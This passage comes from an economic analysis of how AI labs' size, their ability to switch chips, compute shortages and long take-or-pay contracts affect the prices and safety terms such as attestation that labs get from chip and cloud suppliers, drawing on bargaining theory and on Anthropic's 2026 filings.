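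The mechanism needs at least two suppliers that could fill the order, and it matters only if they would otherwise keep prices high. Several cloud providers might be able to fill the same order, though this does not imply that they collude. It is more doubtful that two suppliers could fill an order for the newest accelerators, where Nvidia is dominant.

Buyers can also make suppliers compete by committing to use only one of them. If two suppliers offer somewhat different products and buyers differ in which they prefer, neither supplier has to compete hard for the buyers that favour it. Snyder cites models in which buyers pool their orders and give them all to one supplier. Each supplier then wins either all the orders or none, so the differences between their products protect them less from competition.

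### The difficulty of replacing a large order

A large buyer's threat to leave is weakened by the need to find a large volume elsewhere, a problem small buyers do not have. In Inderst and Montez's model, both sides can adjust after a negotiation fails. The buyer can ask its other suppliers for more, but must cover their extra costs. The seller can offer the unsold goods to its other customers for what the extra units are worth to them.

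Suppose a small lab could buy each unit elsewhere for 10, and its supplier could resell each unit for 8. Any price between 8 and 10 then suits both. A large lab would have to pay 12 per unit elsewhere, because the other suppliers would have to stretch their capacity to serve it. But its supplier could resell the units for only 6 each, because the remaining customers would buy that many extra units only at that lower price. The lab's size therefore makes each side more dependent on the other, and the supplier's bargaining weight determines which effect matters more.

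| Supplier's weight | Price per unit, small lab | Price per unit, large lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.8 | 11.4 |

These numbers are an illustration, but Inderst and Montez prove the general pattern: a larger buyer pays more per unit when buyers' bargaining power is low enough, and less otherwise. If there is only one seller, small buyers have no alternative either, and the larger buyer pays less. The result also depends on what happens after a negotiation breaks down. If every negotiation then restarts from scratch, bargaining power has the opposite effect, and size helps buyers most when their bargaining power is low.

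In a 2001 competition case about container ports, the terminal operators argued that large shipping lines had great leverage over them. The European Commission disagreed, because only a few terminals could handle the largest ships, so the largest lines found it hardest to move their cargo to another terminal. A lab that needs one very large cluster is in much the same position. It matters a great deal to its cloud provider, but few other providers may be able to serve it.

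### Whether anyone else benefits

Even if fewer and larger buyers pay lower prices, Stigler's objection remains. Gaudin studied it in a model where one manufacturer sells to several competing retailers at a simple price per unit. When the number of retailers falls, those that remain have more market power and add larger margins, so customers buy less and the manufacturer loses sales.

The manufacturer may respond by charging the retailers less. Whether it does depends on the pass-through rate, which is how much the retail price rises when the input price rises by a dollar. If that rate is increasing, the surviving retailers' market power pushes retail prices up more sharply, and the manufacturer has a strong reason to cut its price to protect its volume. Gaudin finds that input prices fall under a broad range of demand conditions. This can happen even when the manufacturer makes take-it-or-leave-it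 offers, so the retailers may get a lower price without becoming better at bargaining. But retail prices generally rise, because the retailers' margins grow by more than the input price falls.

Suppose two labs sell the same service, and the price is 100 minus the total quantity sold. Each lab chooses its quantity taking the other's as given. If compute costs 40 per unit, customers pay 60. If the labs merge and compute still costs 40, customers pay 70. To bring the price back to 60, the merged lab would have to get its compute for 20, half the original cost. If it negotiates a 25% discount, to 30, customers still pay 65.

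These results apply to labs that become larger buyers by absorbing a rival. A lab that grows by attracting new customers has not removed a competitor, so more of any discount may reach the public. Even then, some economists expect a "waterbed effect", in which large buyers' discounts come with higher prices for small buyers, so a small AI developer that rents from the same cloud could be worse off.

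A contract that sets only a price per unit causes double marginalisation. If the contract also fixes quantity, this problem disappears, and Björnerstedt and Stennek find that bargaining over inputs causes no loss beyond that from market power in the final market. Labs' contracts often specify volumes, so they may be closer to this case than to Gaudin's. But then a powerful buyer has no excessive supplier margin to remove, and any discount it wins is again a transfer between companies.

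### Evidence from medicine

American drugstores are an unusually clean test of whether a buyer's size alone is enough to restrain sellers. *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals* (Ellison and Snyder, 2010) compares the average wholesale prices that manufacturers charged large chains and independent drugstores for antibiotics in the early 1990s. The chains bought far more than the independents but had no better alternatives. A drugstore normally has to fill a prescription as the doctor wrote it, so if it refuses to stock a patented drug, it loses the sale. Once the patent has expired and several manufacturers make generic copies, any drugstore, large or small, can choose the cheapest.

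Despite their size, the chains received no discount compared with the independents on patented antibiotics, where the seller had a monopoly. On off-patent antibiotics, where sellers competed, they received a discount of at most 2 per cent.

Hospitals and health-maintenance organisations, which insure patients and manage their care, paid substantially less than drugstores. Ellison and Snyder attribute this to formularies, the lists of drugs that these organisations allow their doctors to prescribe. A hospital can drop a patented drug and have its doctors use a similar one, which a drugstore cannot do. This explanation is plausible, but hospitals differ from drugstores in other ways, so the comparison is less clean than the one between chains and independents. Earlier research generally found that formularies reduced spending on drugs but not total spending on health care, because doctors and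 patients substituted other kinds of treatment.

Sorensen's 2003 study of insurers and hospitals in Connecticut had a similar result. As Ellison and Snyder summarise it, large insurers got slightly better prices, but insurers that could channel patients to cheaper hospitals got much better ones. In the antibiotics data, size and the ability to switch reinforce each other slightly, but Sorensen found no significant effect of that kind. In British groceries, a 2008 Competition Commission inquiry found that large retailers got significant discounts on their own store brands, which many suppliers could make, but not on manufacturers' brands.

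Hospital mergers can even leave buyers worse off. Grennan's 2013 study of coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, found that merged hospitals might have less power over manufacturers. Bonnet, Bouamra-Mechemache and Molina (2023), in *An Empirical Model of Bargaining with Equilibrium of Fear*, explain that hospitals prefer different manufacturers, and while they buy separately, a manufacturer can offer a low price to those that prefer a rival. After a merger, it must charge them all the same price, so it has more reason to keep that price high, since any cut would also go to the hospitals that already favour its stents.

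In a 2017 study of hospitals and health insurers, Ho and Lee simulated removing one insurer from the market. According to Bonnet and colleagues, this increased the remaining insurers' power over hospitals only if the missing insurer had been a weak competitor. When a strong competitor disappears, the others can raise their premiums more, so they earn more from each hospital contract and have more to lose if negotiations fail. Even where the insurers gained power, their customers paid less only if premiums were also negotiated.

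### Evidence from shops and television

Bonnet and colleagues reached a similarly discouraging conclusion about French soft drinks. They had retail prices and quantities from households' purchase records, but the contracts between manufacturers and retailers were confidential, so they inferred wholesale prices from a model. They estimated that retailers captured more than 65 per cent of the surplus from those contracts. In their simulations, mergers between retailers weakened the retailers' bargaining position and raised both wholesale and retail prices. The mergers were still profitable because the retailers faced less competition for shoppers.

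This finding depends partly on timing. In Bonnet and colleagues' model, retailers set shop prices after negotiating wholesale prices. Sheu and Taragin (2021) assumed that both are set at the same time and found that mergers between buyers improve the buyers' bargaining position. Bonnet and colleagues argue that this assumption is unrealistic because supermarkets can change shop prices so easily. They are probably right about supermarkets, but simulated mergers are still weaker evidence than observed prices because their results depend on such assumptions.

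Cable television offers the best evidence for large discounts. In *Size Effects and Bargaining Power in the Multichannel Television Industry*, Doudchenko and Yurukoglu (2016) used a model of the negotiations to estimate that distributors as large as Comcast pay about 25 per cent less for programmes than smaller distributors do. Chipty (1995), in *Horizontal Integration for Bargaining Power*, inferred operators' costs from what they offered viewers. Large operators charged subscribers less, which is consistent with paying less for channels and passing on some of the saving, but other cost advantages could have the same effect.

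Chipty and Snyder (1999), in *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining*, tested the mechanism in the two-block example more directly. Channels earn advertising revenue as well as fees, and the paper used a panel of advertising revenues to estimate how a channel's surplus changes as it reaches more households. The estimates indicated a convex function, in which case a merger worsens the buyers' position. This result suggests that the 25 per cent discount had another cause, which is possible because the curve is only one of several reasons why a large buyer might pay a different price.

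Older studies compared industries across whole economies to see whether sellers' profits were lower where buyers were more concentrated. Snyder reports that they often were, but the studies could not establish why. Concentrated buyers may bargain better, or sellers may find it harder to collude when they have only a few large customers. Björnerstedt and Stennek show that the pattern could arise without collusion.

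According to Ellison and Snyder, studies of how share prices react to takeovers generally find that mergers between buyers harm suppliers only when the suppliers are concentrated. This makes sense, since suppliers in a competitive industry have little excess profit to lose. Together with the antibiotics results, the finding suggests that a buyer's size helps most when sellers are few enough to earn high profits but numerous enough to give the buyer a choice.

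### Evidence from the laboratory

Laboratory experimenters can set the costs and values that field researchers have to estimate. In *Do Buyer-Size Discounts Depend on the Curvature of the Surplus Function?*, Normann, Ruffle and Snyder (2007) had one seller bargain with several buyers of different sizes and varied how the seller's costs changed with output. Large buyers got discounts only when each additional unit cost the seller more than the one before, as the bargaining model predicts.

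The experiment shows that the two-block reasoning describes how people bargain when they know the costs. It is much weaker evidence of how important that reasoning is in a real market, where the parties may not know each other's costs. Snyder is also a co-author of the antibiotics study and one of the cable studies, so the literature is less independent than one would guess from the number of papers.

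Engle-Warnick and Ruffle used a different design in 2002, a posted-offer market in which a monopoly seller announces a price and the buyers decide how much to purchase. Buyers cannot make a counter-offer, so they can push for a lower price only by refusing purchases that would have been profitable. Ellison and Snyder list later work by the same pair among the experimental studies that document advantages of buyer size. A seller with only a few buyers loses a large part of its sales when one refuses, so it may charge less to avoid a refusal. Refusing would hurt a lab that is racing its rivals, because going without compute delays its next model.

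### Buyer size and safety terms

Nearly all this evidence concerns prices, and none of these studies measures security, inspection or restrictions on other customers. In the bargaining model, as with one supplier and one lab, the parties will adopt attestation if it is worth more to the lab than it costs the supplier. If that cost is the same for every block, a merger that wins a discount saves the labs money without changing whether the parties adopt attestation. The merged lab could spend the saving on safety or on more chips.

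A buyer's size can affect whether a safety feature with a large one-off cost gets developed. Suppose a chip designer must spend 14 to develop a new security feature, which it can then provide to any number of labs at no extra cost. Two labs each value the feature at 10. If each expects the other's deal to go ahead, each will treat the feature as free to provide and agree to pay only 5, half of what the feature is worth to it. The designer would lose 4, so it does not develop the feature, even though the labs together value it at 6 more than it costs. If the labs merged, they could not rely on another buyer to cover the development cost. The merged lab would split the gain of 6 with the designer and pay 17, compared with the 10 that the separate labs would pay in total, and the feature would be developed.

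Powerful buyers might also discourage suppliers from investing in better products by taking too much of the profit, but Inderst and Wey (2005), in *How Strong Buyers Spur Upstream Innovation*, argue that they can instead encourage investment. Suppose a supplier could spend 4 now to save 6 later on the cost of providing attestation. If it expects to split every gain equally with the lab, it will keep only 3, so it does not invest. But suppose the lab is large enough to have a credible alternative and stays only because the supplier matches it. The lab then gets what its alternative is worth, whatever the supplier's costs are, so the supplier keeps the whole 6 and invests. Inderst and Wey studied investments that reduce costs, so their argument applies better to making security cheaper than to making it stronger. The argument also fails if buyer power means taking a larger share of every gain.

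A large lab's size does not ensure that its supplier will keep an other-customer term. Björnerstedt and Stennek consider a supplier that would like to promise one buyer that it will sell nothing to the buyer's competitor. After agreeing, the supplier can gain by making a separate deal with the competitor, so the promise is not credible by itself. A lab that wants its cloud provider to turn away careless developers would have the same difficulty, unless it could see whom the provider served and penalise a breach.

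The evidence suggests that labs gain little from being few and large unless they can switch suppliers, at least on price and on safety terms that a lab must give up money to get. They are best placed when at least two suppliers can fill the whole order, additional units are costly for the current supplier to provide, and that supplier would struggle to resell what the lab stops buying. Cloud contracts may sometimes meet these conditions, but purchases of the newest Nvidia chips are less likely to. In that market, a large lab with software written for one kind of chip is in a similar position to the drugstore chain buying a patented antibiotic. To bargain as a hospital does, the lab would need to be able to move its models to another company's chips.

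## Switching chips, building chips and the effect of shortage

If talks with a supplier fail, a lab can rent the same chips from another cloud, move its work to another chip family, design its own chip, or make do with less compute. The lab's disagreement payoff is what it would earn from the best of these options.

In the worked example of one supplier and one lab, the lab would get $20 million without a deal, and the price was $115 million. Suppose the lab adapts its software to a second kind of chip, which raises its disagreement payoff to $40 million. The joint surplus falls from $50 million to $30 million, and with equal bargaining weights the price falls to $105 million. If adapting the software cost $8 million, the lab is $2 million better off without having moved any work to the second chip.

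If outside offers matter only when a party would really leave, an alternative lowers the price only when it is worth more to the lab than the deal itself. The price is then 110 and the lab gets 50, so an alternative worth 40 changes nothing. One worth 60 would bring the price down to 100.

Renting the same chips from another cloud provider takes the least engineering, but it gives a lab more bargaining power only over its cloud provider. If both clouds use Nvidia's chips, the lab is just as dependent on Nvidia as before. A lab that owns its data centres avoids the cloud provider's margin, but it still needs a chip designer. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, and The Indian Express cites three unnamed people who say that Google is supplying chips for Anthropic sites in New York, Texas and elsewhere.

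### What moving to another chip involves

Researchers mostly write their models in general frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX, which run on several kinds of chip. Switching chips is harder at the layer below, where small programs called kernels specify how the chip carries out each operation and which numbers it keeps in its fastest memory. Kernels for Nvidia GPUs usually depend on CUDA, Nvidia's own programming platform, and do not run on a TPU or a Trainium chip. A compiler can generate new kernels, but they are often slow. When a company spends billions of dollars on compute, a gain of a few per cent saves enough to pay many engineers to write better kernels by hand.

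Networking is another obstacle. A large model is spread over many chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's newest racks connect dozens of GPUs through switches, so each can reach any other directly, whereas Google has typically linked each TPU to its neighbours in a grid. Dividing the model in a way that suits one layout can leave chips in the other waiting for data, so engineers who switch may have to divide it differently. They also have to learn new tools for finding faults, and few people know two systems well.

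The lab then has to check whether the new chips' arithmetic changes the model's results enough to matter. Chips round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, 256 + 1 rounds to 256 because the format can't represent 257. So (256 + 1) − 256 gives 0, while (256 − 256) + 1 gives 1. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format to limit such errors, but two chip families will still produce slightly different results from the same model.

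Switching chips is easier for serving a finished model than for training a new one. When a lab serves a model, the weights stay fixed and each request needs relatively few chips. The lab can send 1 per cent of its traffic to the new chips, compare the answers and switch back if they are worse. A training run can keep thousands of chips working in sync for weeks, and one slow chip holds up the rest. Each training step changes the weights, so a small numerical error can affect every later step, and the lab may not notice until it has lost much of the run.

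Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst quoted by Mint, agrees that switching is hardest for training and thinks only the biggest AI companies can afford it. OpenAI's choices fit this view. It began renting TPUs in 2025 in the hope of making serving cheaper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI turns to Google's AI chips to power its products, source says*, and its own first chip is also for serving.

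### Anthropic's four chip families

Anthropic has made the strongest public claim about switching between chips. In its S-1, the document a company files with United States regulators before selling shares to the public, it says it manages capacity from Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, Nvidia and AMD as "a single, fungible pool". Its software sends each job to the chips that run it most productively. Anthropic says this flexibility took years and a lot of money to build. It was seeking investors when it wrote this, and it does not say what share of its work runs on each chip.

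The table adds up Anthropic's contracts listed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The totals are rough because they mix minimum payments, upper limits and estimates, and the contracts run for different periods.

| Chips | Suppliers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPUs | Broadcom, Google and other TPU providers | $401–426 billion |
| Nvidia GPUs | SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda | about $251 billion |
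| Amazon's cloud, including Trainium | Amazon | at least $110 billion |
| AMD GPUs | AMD | over $20 billion |

Forlini's headline figure of $567 billion is well below the sum of about $800 billion, and Anthropic left the total blank in its filing. In the table, TPUs make up about half of the commitments and Nvidia's chips just under a third. Anthropic rents Nvidia's chips from four unrelated companies, so it can use competition among them to negotiate better terms. It is less able to do that with TPUs, because Google controls the design. Anthropic has reduced its dependence on Nvidia partly by depending more on Google and Amazon, which are also its two largest investors, according to The Indian Express. Google also trains competing models.

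The share of Anthropic's work that could move at short notice is harder to estimate. Serving customers took at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Training, research and internal use took at least 66 per cent, but internal use includes running finished Claude models for its own staff, which should be about as portable as serving customers. The movable share could therefore be well above 27 per cent. Anthropic must pay for most of this capacity whether or not it uses it, so for now its flexibility gives it leverage mainly over future purchases.

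### OpenAI's own chip and its talks with Google

OpenAI (2026) announced its first chip, Jalapeño, in June. Broadcom turned the design into a manufacturable chip, and the companies say it took nine months to get from the initial design to one ready for the factory. OpenAI expects the first deployment by the end of 2026. It says the chip did much more work per watt than the best current chips in early tests, but it was still measuring final performance at the time. Broadcom's chief executive has said early samples cut the cost of serving models by about half compared with a typical GPU, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. Broadcom profits from the chip, and no outsider has published a test of it. HotHardware adds that OpenAI still relies heavily on Nvidia for training.

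Designing a chip costs a lot up front but saves money on each unit. Suppose a lab spends $500 million on a design and can then make each chip for $10,000, and Nvidia sells an equivalent chip for $30,000. The lab recovers the design cost after 25,000 chips. Nvidia might respond by cutting its price to just under $10,000, in which case the lab would buy from Nvidia instead and recover the design cost through the discount. Both calculations assume that the lab can get as many of its own chips made as it wants.

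A lab might also announce a chip only to worry its suppliers. The Next Platform's *Only A Few AI Platforms Can Survive* describes OpenAI's project as a way to keep pressure on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and dismisses a similar promise from Elon Musk's companies as a tactic for getting cheaper GPUs. These are a trade journalist's opinions. A supplier that knows how long chip development takes should not worry about an announcement alone, but it would find it harder to ignore engineering samples running a real model, which OpenAI says it has.

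OpenAI also intends to buy TPUs, according to a person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026). As of late October 2026 the terms were not final, and both companies declined to comment. Oracle announced on 27 October that it would offer TPUs in its cloud. Labs will then be able to rent them from a company that doesn't train competing frontier models, although Oracle will still have to get the chips from Google.

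### Opinions and evidence on price

Moorhead thinks a customer that can move work between four platforms "negotiates very differently than one that can't", and that this could weaken Nvidia's pricing power. Brad Gastwirth of Circular Technology, also quoted by Mint, sees no major near-term threat to Nvidia, because it keeps its advantages in performance, networking and software. Neither cites a price that Anthropic or anyone else obtained by threatening to switch, and there seem to be no public measurements of this effect.

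Nvidia's profit margins offer an indirect test. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8 per cent in the quarter to 25 October 2026, up from 73.4 per cent a year earlier, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Nvidia expects it to fall to between 71 and 72 per cent next quarter, but it attributes the fall to more expensive components and plans new prices to recover some of the cost. When an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to compete with its customers' own chips, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, avoided the question, Tom's Hardware reports.

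This record suggests that rivals have not forced Nvidia to cut prices, though it might have charged even more without them. They are still small beside Nvidia, whose AI chips brought in nearly $200 billion in 2025, compared with tens of billions for TPUs and "multiple billions" for Trainium, according to figures in The Indian Express.

### When another customer is waiting

In the earlier example of a supplier with two blocks of capacity, a large lab could get a discount if the second block cost more to provide than the first. Now suppose capacity is short. The lab still values each block at 10, but another customer would pay 9 for each. The supplier gives up 9 by selling the lab one block, so the gain from the deal is 1. With equal bargaining weights, they split that gain and the price is 9.5. For two blocks, the lab's value is 20 and the supplier gives up 18. They split the gain of 2, so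 the lab pays 19, or 9.5 per block, and gets no discount for its size.

The price no longer depends on the cost of running the blocks, and it hardly depends on bargaining strength. The table assumes each block costs the supplier 4.

| Supplier's weight | Price per block, nobody else waiting | Price per block, another customer would pay 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 9.4 | 9.9 |

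A size discount returns if few other customers are waiting. If they would pay 9 for one block but only 6 for a second, the supplier could get 15 by selling both blocks to them instead of to the lab. The lab then pays 17.5 for the two, or 8.75 each. A very large lab may get such a discount even during a shortage, because the supplier would have to find many smaller customers to replace it.

Shortage also affects safety terms when the price is fixed. Suppose the price is 9.5 and attestation costs the supplier 0.8 per block. Serving the lab would leave the supplier with 8.7, so it would rather sell to the customer who pays 9 and does not ask for attestation. If no other customer is waiting and the price is fixed at 7, the supplier would accept the term, because the 6.2 it keeps is well above its running cost of 4. If the lab can offer a higher price, the earlier rule applies with or without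 a shortage, and the two agree on attestation whenever it is worth more than 0.8 per block to the lab.

### How short capacity is

Kress told investors in November that demand was "far exceeding supply", according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. As a seller, she has an interest in saying so, but prices support her claim. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rents since January 2026 had risen 160 per cent for Nvidia's H200 and 120 per cent for its newer B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Rents for the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, rose 35 per cent, although chips that old normally get cheaper. Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that Nebius, an AI cloud, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October.

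The exact size of these increases is doubtful. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져* (정, 2026) reports that the H100's rent on Ornn, a platform for trading compute, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Comparing an advertised price with a transaction price could therefore show a false trend. These are also short-term rents, and a lab that reserves a whole site for years will pay a different price. But they indicate what the next customer in line would pay, which is the 9 in the example.

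Memory is also scarce, and the research firm TrendForce expects it to remain so through 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. The listed price of one Nvidia workstation card rose 87 per cent, from about $8,565 in March 2025 to $16,000. In The Next Platform's view, high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and electricity limit supply more than the processors themselves do. It gives no figures for electricity, so the evidence for that constraint is weaker.

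The shortage affects labs directly. Anthropic says that its customers have consistently wanted more than its compute could provide, and that when it runs short it buys extra capacity for short periods, usually at a higher price per unit. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar spent. The last dollar spent probably brought in less than the average, but making do with less compute would still be expensive. Anthropic could take capacity from research to keep its customers, but that would delay its next model. It could also run its models more efficiently, as it says it did with Opus 5.5, but that takes time.

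### Who gets scarce chips

Chip suppliers don't always raise prices until demand matches supply. Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to honour orders at the prices already agreed, so an old order can be worth more than a new one. When chips don't go to the highest bidders, the supplier needs another way to decide who gets them and when.

One way to allocate scarce compute is a queue, which favours customers that order early. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A lab that rejects a deal over a safety term may lose its place and wait many months for another, even if the next supplier charges no more.

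Suppliers can also favour customers that pay in advance, but paying early raises the buyer's real cost. If a lab borrows at 10 per cent and pays 9.5 for a block a year early, the block costs it 10.45, which is more than the 10 it is worth. A rich lab can bear this more easily than a poor one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. The New Indian Express notes that large technology companies can secure supply through long agreements, while smaller ones may pay more. Size can therefore bring earlier and more certain delivery even without a discount.

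Relationships also affect who gets chips, sometimes in unexpected ways. Demand from outside customers such as Anthropic has been so strong that Google's own research teams have had to wait for TPUs, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI wants to buy AI chips from Google*. In 2025, Google was reportedly not renting its most powerful TPUs to OpenAI. That report relies on a single unnamed Google Cloud employee, and the policy may have changed, since OpenAI now reportedly intends to buy TPUs. A supplier with this much discretion can also make a troublesome customer wait without breaking any contract. Anthropic has criticised Nvidia for selling chips to China, and there is no public sign that Nvidia punished it, but a lab with fewer alternatives might hesitate to ask for a safety term.

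### Different designers, the same factories

Switching to another designer may not get a lab more chips, because rival designers often rely on the same foundry and memory makers. TSMC reportedly manufactures Jalapeño, which uses high-bandwidth memory. Broadcom works on both Jalapeño and the TPU, so a lab that leaves Nvidia for either chip will have Broadcom in its supply chain.

Suppose the memory makers can supply enough memory for 100 accelerators of any brand. A lab that moves from Nvidia to Google's TPUs may get chips sooner or pay less. But if every lab moves, there are still only 100 accelerators, and Google must buy the memory that Nvidia would have bought. A chip that does more work with less memory would ease the shortage, but switching designers alone mostly changes who profits from the shortage. Competition among designers could shrink Nvidia's margin and leave the memory makers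 with more of the money.

Nvidia has also secured much of the supply in advance. Hardwareluxx reports that, besides its memory agreements, Nvidia has a deal worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor. It also reports that Kinsus, which makes substrates (the boards on which chips sit), is to expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the present level. A lab with an excellent chip design of its own could still be unable to get the parts because Nvidia has already booked them.

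### If capacity became plentiful

Ken Griffin, who runs the investment firm Citadel, compares GPUs to airlines because GPUs cost very little to run once bought. He told Bloomberg that with overcapacity, "pricing goes into freefall". Current rents point the other way from his prediction, but the reasoning is sound. Suppose a lab values a block at 10, the block costs 1 to run, and nobody else wants it. With one supplier and equal bargaining weights, the lab pays 5.5. With two suppliers that both have idle blocks, each has reason to undercut the other until the price is close to 1.

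Nvidia's commitments could speed up such a change. It has agreed to buy $203 billion of components and manufacturing capacity in the year to January 2028 and another $92 billion in the year after. If demand fell, Nvidia would still owe most of that money, so it would be better off selling chips at a thin margin than leaving the parts unused. The ability to switch chips would then be worth much more to a lab, because other designers would have chips to spare. Idle capacity in small, scattered sites would not help a lab that needs one huge cluster, and a lab that had committed its budget years ahead would gain little from lower prices.

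A glut would have mixed effects on safety terms. A supplier with unused capacity would find it harder to refuse attestation to a lab that might leave, but turning away a careless developer would cost it more than in a shortage. In a shortage, a supplier that refuses a customer paying 9 can rent the block to the next in line for perhaps 8.5, and loses only 0.5. In a glut, a supplier that could have charged that developer 5.5 loses 4.5, because the block stands empty.

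## Long contracts, supplier finance and the cost of a pause

A supplier worried that its building may stand empty will consider that risk before construction starts. Suppose a lab wants a data-centre hall with power and cooling that suit only the lab's kind of chip. The hall costs 60 to build and 10 to run, the lab values its use at 120, and no other tenant would pay more than the running cost. If the two agree before building begins, the joint surplus is 120 − 60 − 10 = 50, and with equal bargaining weights the price is 95.

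If the supplier builds first and bargains afterwards, it has spent the 60 whether or not the two sides reach a deal. The gain from a deal is now 120 − 10 = 110, so each side gets 55 and the price drops to 65. The supplier's 55 does not cover the 60 it spent. A supplier that expects this will not build, and the two sides lose the surplus of 50. Economists call this problem hold-up. One side makes an investment that it cannot easily redeploy, and the other then demands better terms.

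An advance contract prevents this only if the lab cannot cancel it. If the lab could cancel once the hall was finished, it could threaten to leave and bargain the price back down to 65. Suppliers therefore ask for take-or-pay terms, which require the lab to pay for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it.

Labs face hold-up too. Once a lab has adapted its software to a cluster and promised customers a service that runs on it, moving would be expensive, and the supplier could raise the price as soon as the contract allowed. A price fixed for several years therefore protects the lab as well.

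In return, both sides give up flexibility. The lab, for example, still pays 95 if rents elsewhere fall to 50. Now suppose the lab decides two years into the contract that it wants attestation. On the earlier figures, the two sides can still agree on a price of 13, just as they would have at the start. But the lab can't threaten to take its business elsewhere, so it has little hope of getting the term without paying, and it may not have the 13 if it has committed all its cash to capacity.

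### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic's 2026 listing documents are the fullest public account of such contracts. The table compares amounts, in billions of dollars, from a confidential September draft with those from the public filings of October and early November. Reuters described the draft in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, and most of the later amounts come from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

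| Supplier | September draft | Public filings | Runs until | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 111.1 | 121.3 | July 2033 | Google's serious breach |
| Amazon | 110 | 110 | April 2036 | Amazon's serious breach |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | May 2033 | Microsoft's serious breach |
| Broadcom-related leases | 161.2 | about 161 | five-year leases | a default |
| SpaceX | up to 84.5 | up to 120.5 | 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
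| AMD | over 20 | over 20 | not stated | unmet conditions on price and finance |
| Nscale | not counted | 44.6 | 2033 | late delivery |
| Lambda | not counted | 41.3 | 2034 | for most of it, Lambda's failure to secure a site |
| Sum | about 518 | about 664 | | |

If Anthropic uses less of Google's or Amazon's capacity than it promised, it must pay the difference. The amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom total about 80 per cent of the September sum. Reuters described the same share as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

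Journalists published several other totals, which differ mainly in what they count. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion. The first public filing put Google's minimum at $114.5 billion, which brings the total for the eight suppliers to $657 billion. Adding the $125 billion to $150 billion of further Google chips that Anthropic expects between 2028 and 2031 gives a maximum of $807 billion, the same as MarketWatch's. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that Fortune's range of $542 billion to $567 billion adds the same chips to a narrower base of $417 billion.

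On 2 November, Anthropic put its total purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company raised this to $900.9 billion on 10 November. The $895.4 billion excludes the further Google chips but still exceeds the sum for the eight suppliers by about $230 billion. Payments continue until 2045, whereas none of the eight deals appears to run past 2036, so some of the difference must come from other contracts, most likely leases of data-centre buildings.

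The total also mixes firm and conditional promises. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that about $213.8 billion depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing, or on termination rights. Only $4.3 billion of that falls due by 30 September 2027. SpaceX alone would receive about $9 billion between July and September 2027, when either side could have ended its agreements, so the $213.8 billion evidently excludes those payments. Anthropic may therefore be able to avoid paying some of the remaining $681.6 billion as well.

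About $70 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 onwards. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year. The company has to grow quickly to pay its suppliers, but most of its customers have committed to very little future spending. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 per cent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can leave at short notice. Anthropic is offering discounts to customers who sign for several years.

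Anthropic accepted this risk partly because flexible capacity is expensive. In the third quarter, the short-term compute it bought to cover shortages cost $5.0 billion, about half of its compute and infrastructure expense. It also keeps some flexibility through its Anthropic Direct programme, in which it reserves data-centre space early and commits to chips later, when it knows better what it needs.

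### Promises that depend on other companies

A contract the lab cannot cancel does not guarantee that the capacity will arrive. Anthropic warns that some of its providers need outside finance to buy chips, and that without it they may deliver late, deliver less or ask for more money. Nscale, a young AI cloud, had not signed a financing agreement for the West Virginia site it is to build for Anthropic, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей*. If Nscale misses its deadlines, Anthropic may be able to leave without paying, but it would still have to find the capacity elsewhere.

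Lambda, another AI cloud, depends on Nvidia. Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal* reports that Nvidia sells Lambda its chips, owns part of the company and holds the lease on the Texas data centre where Anthropic's work is to run. Nvidia could therefore affect whether Lambda can fulfil its contract with Anthropic.

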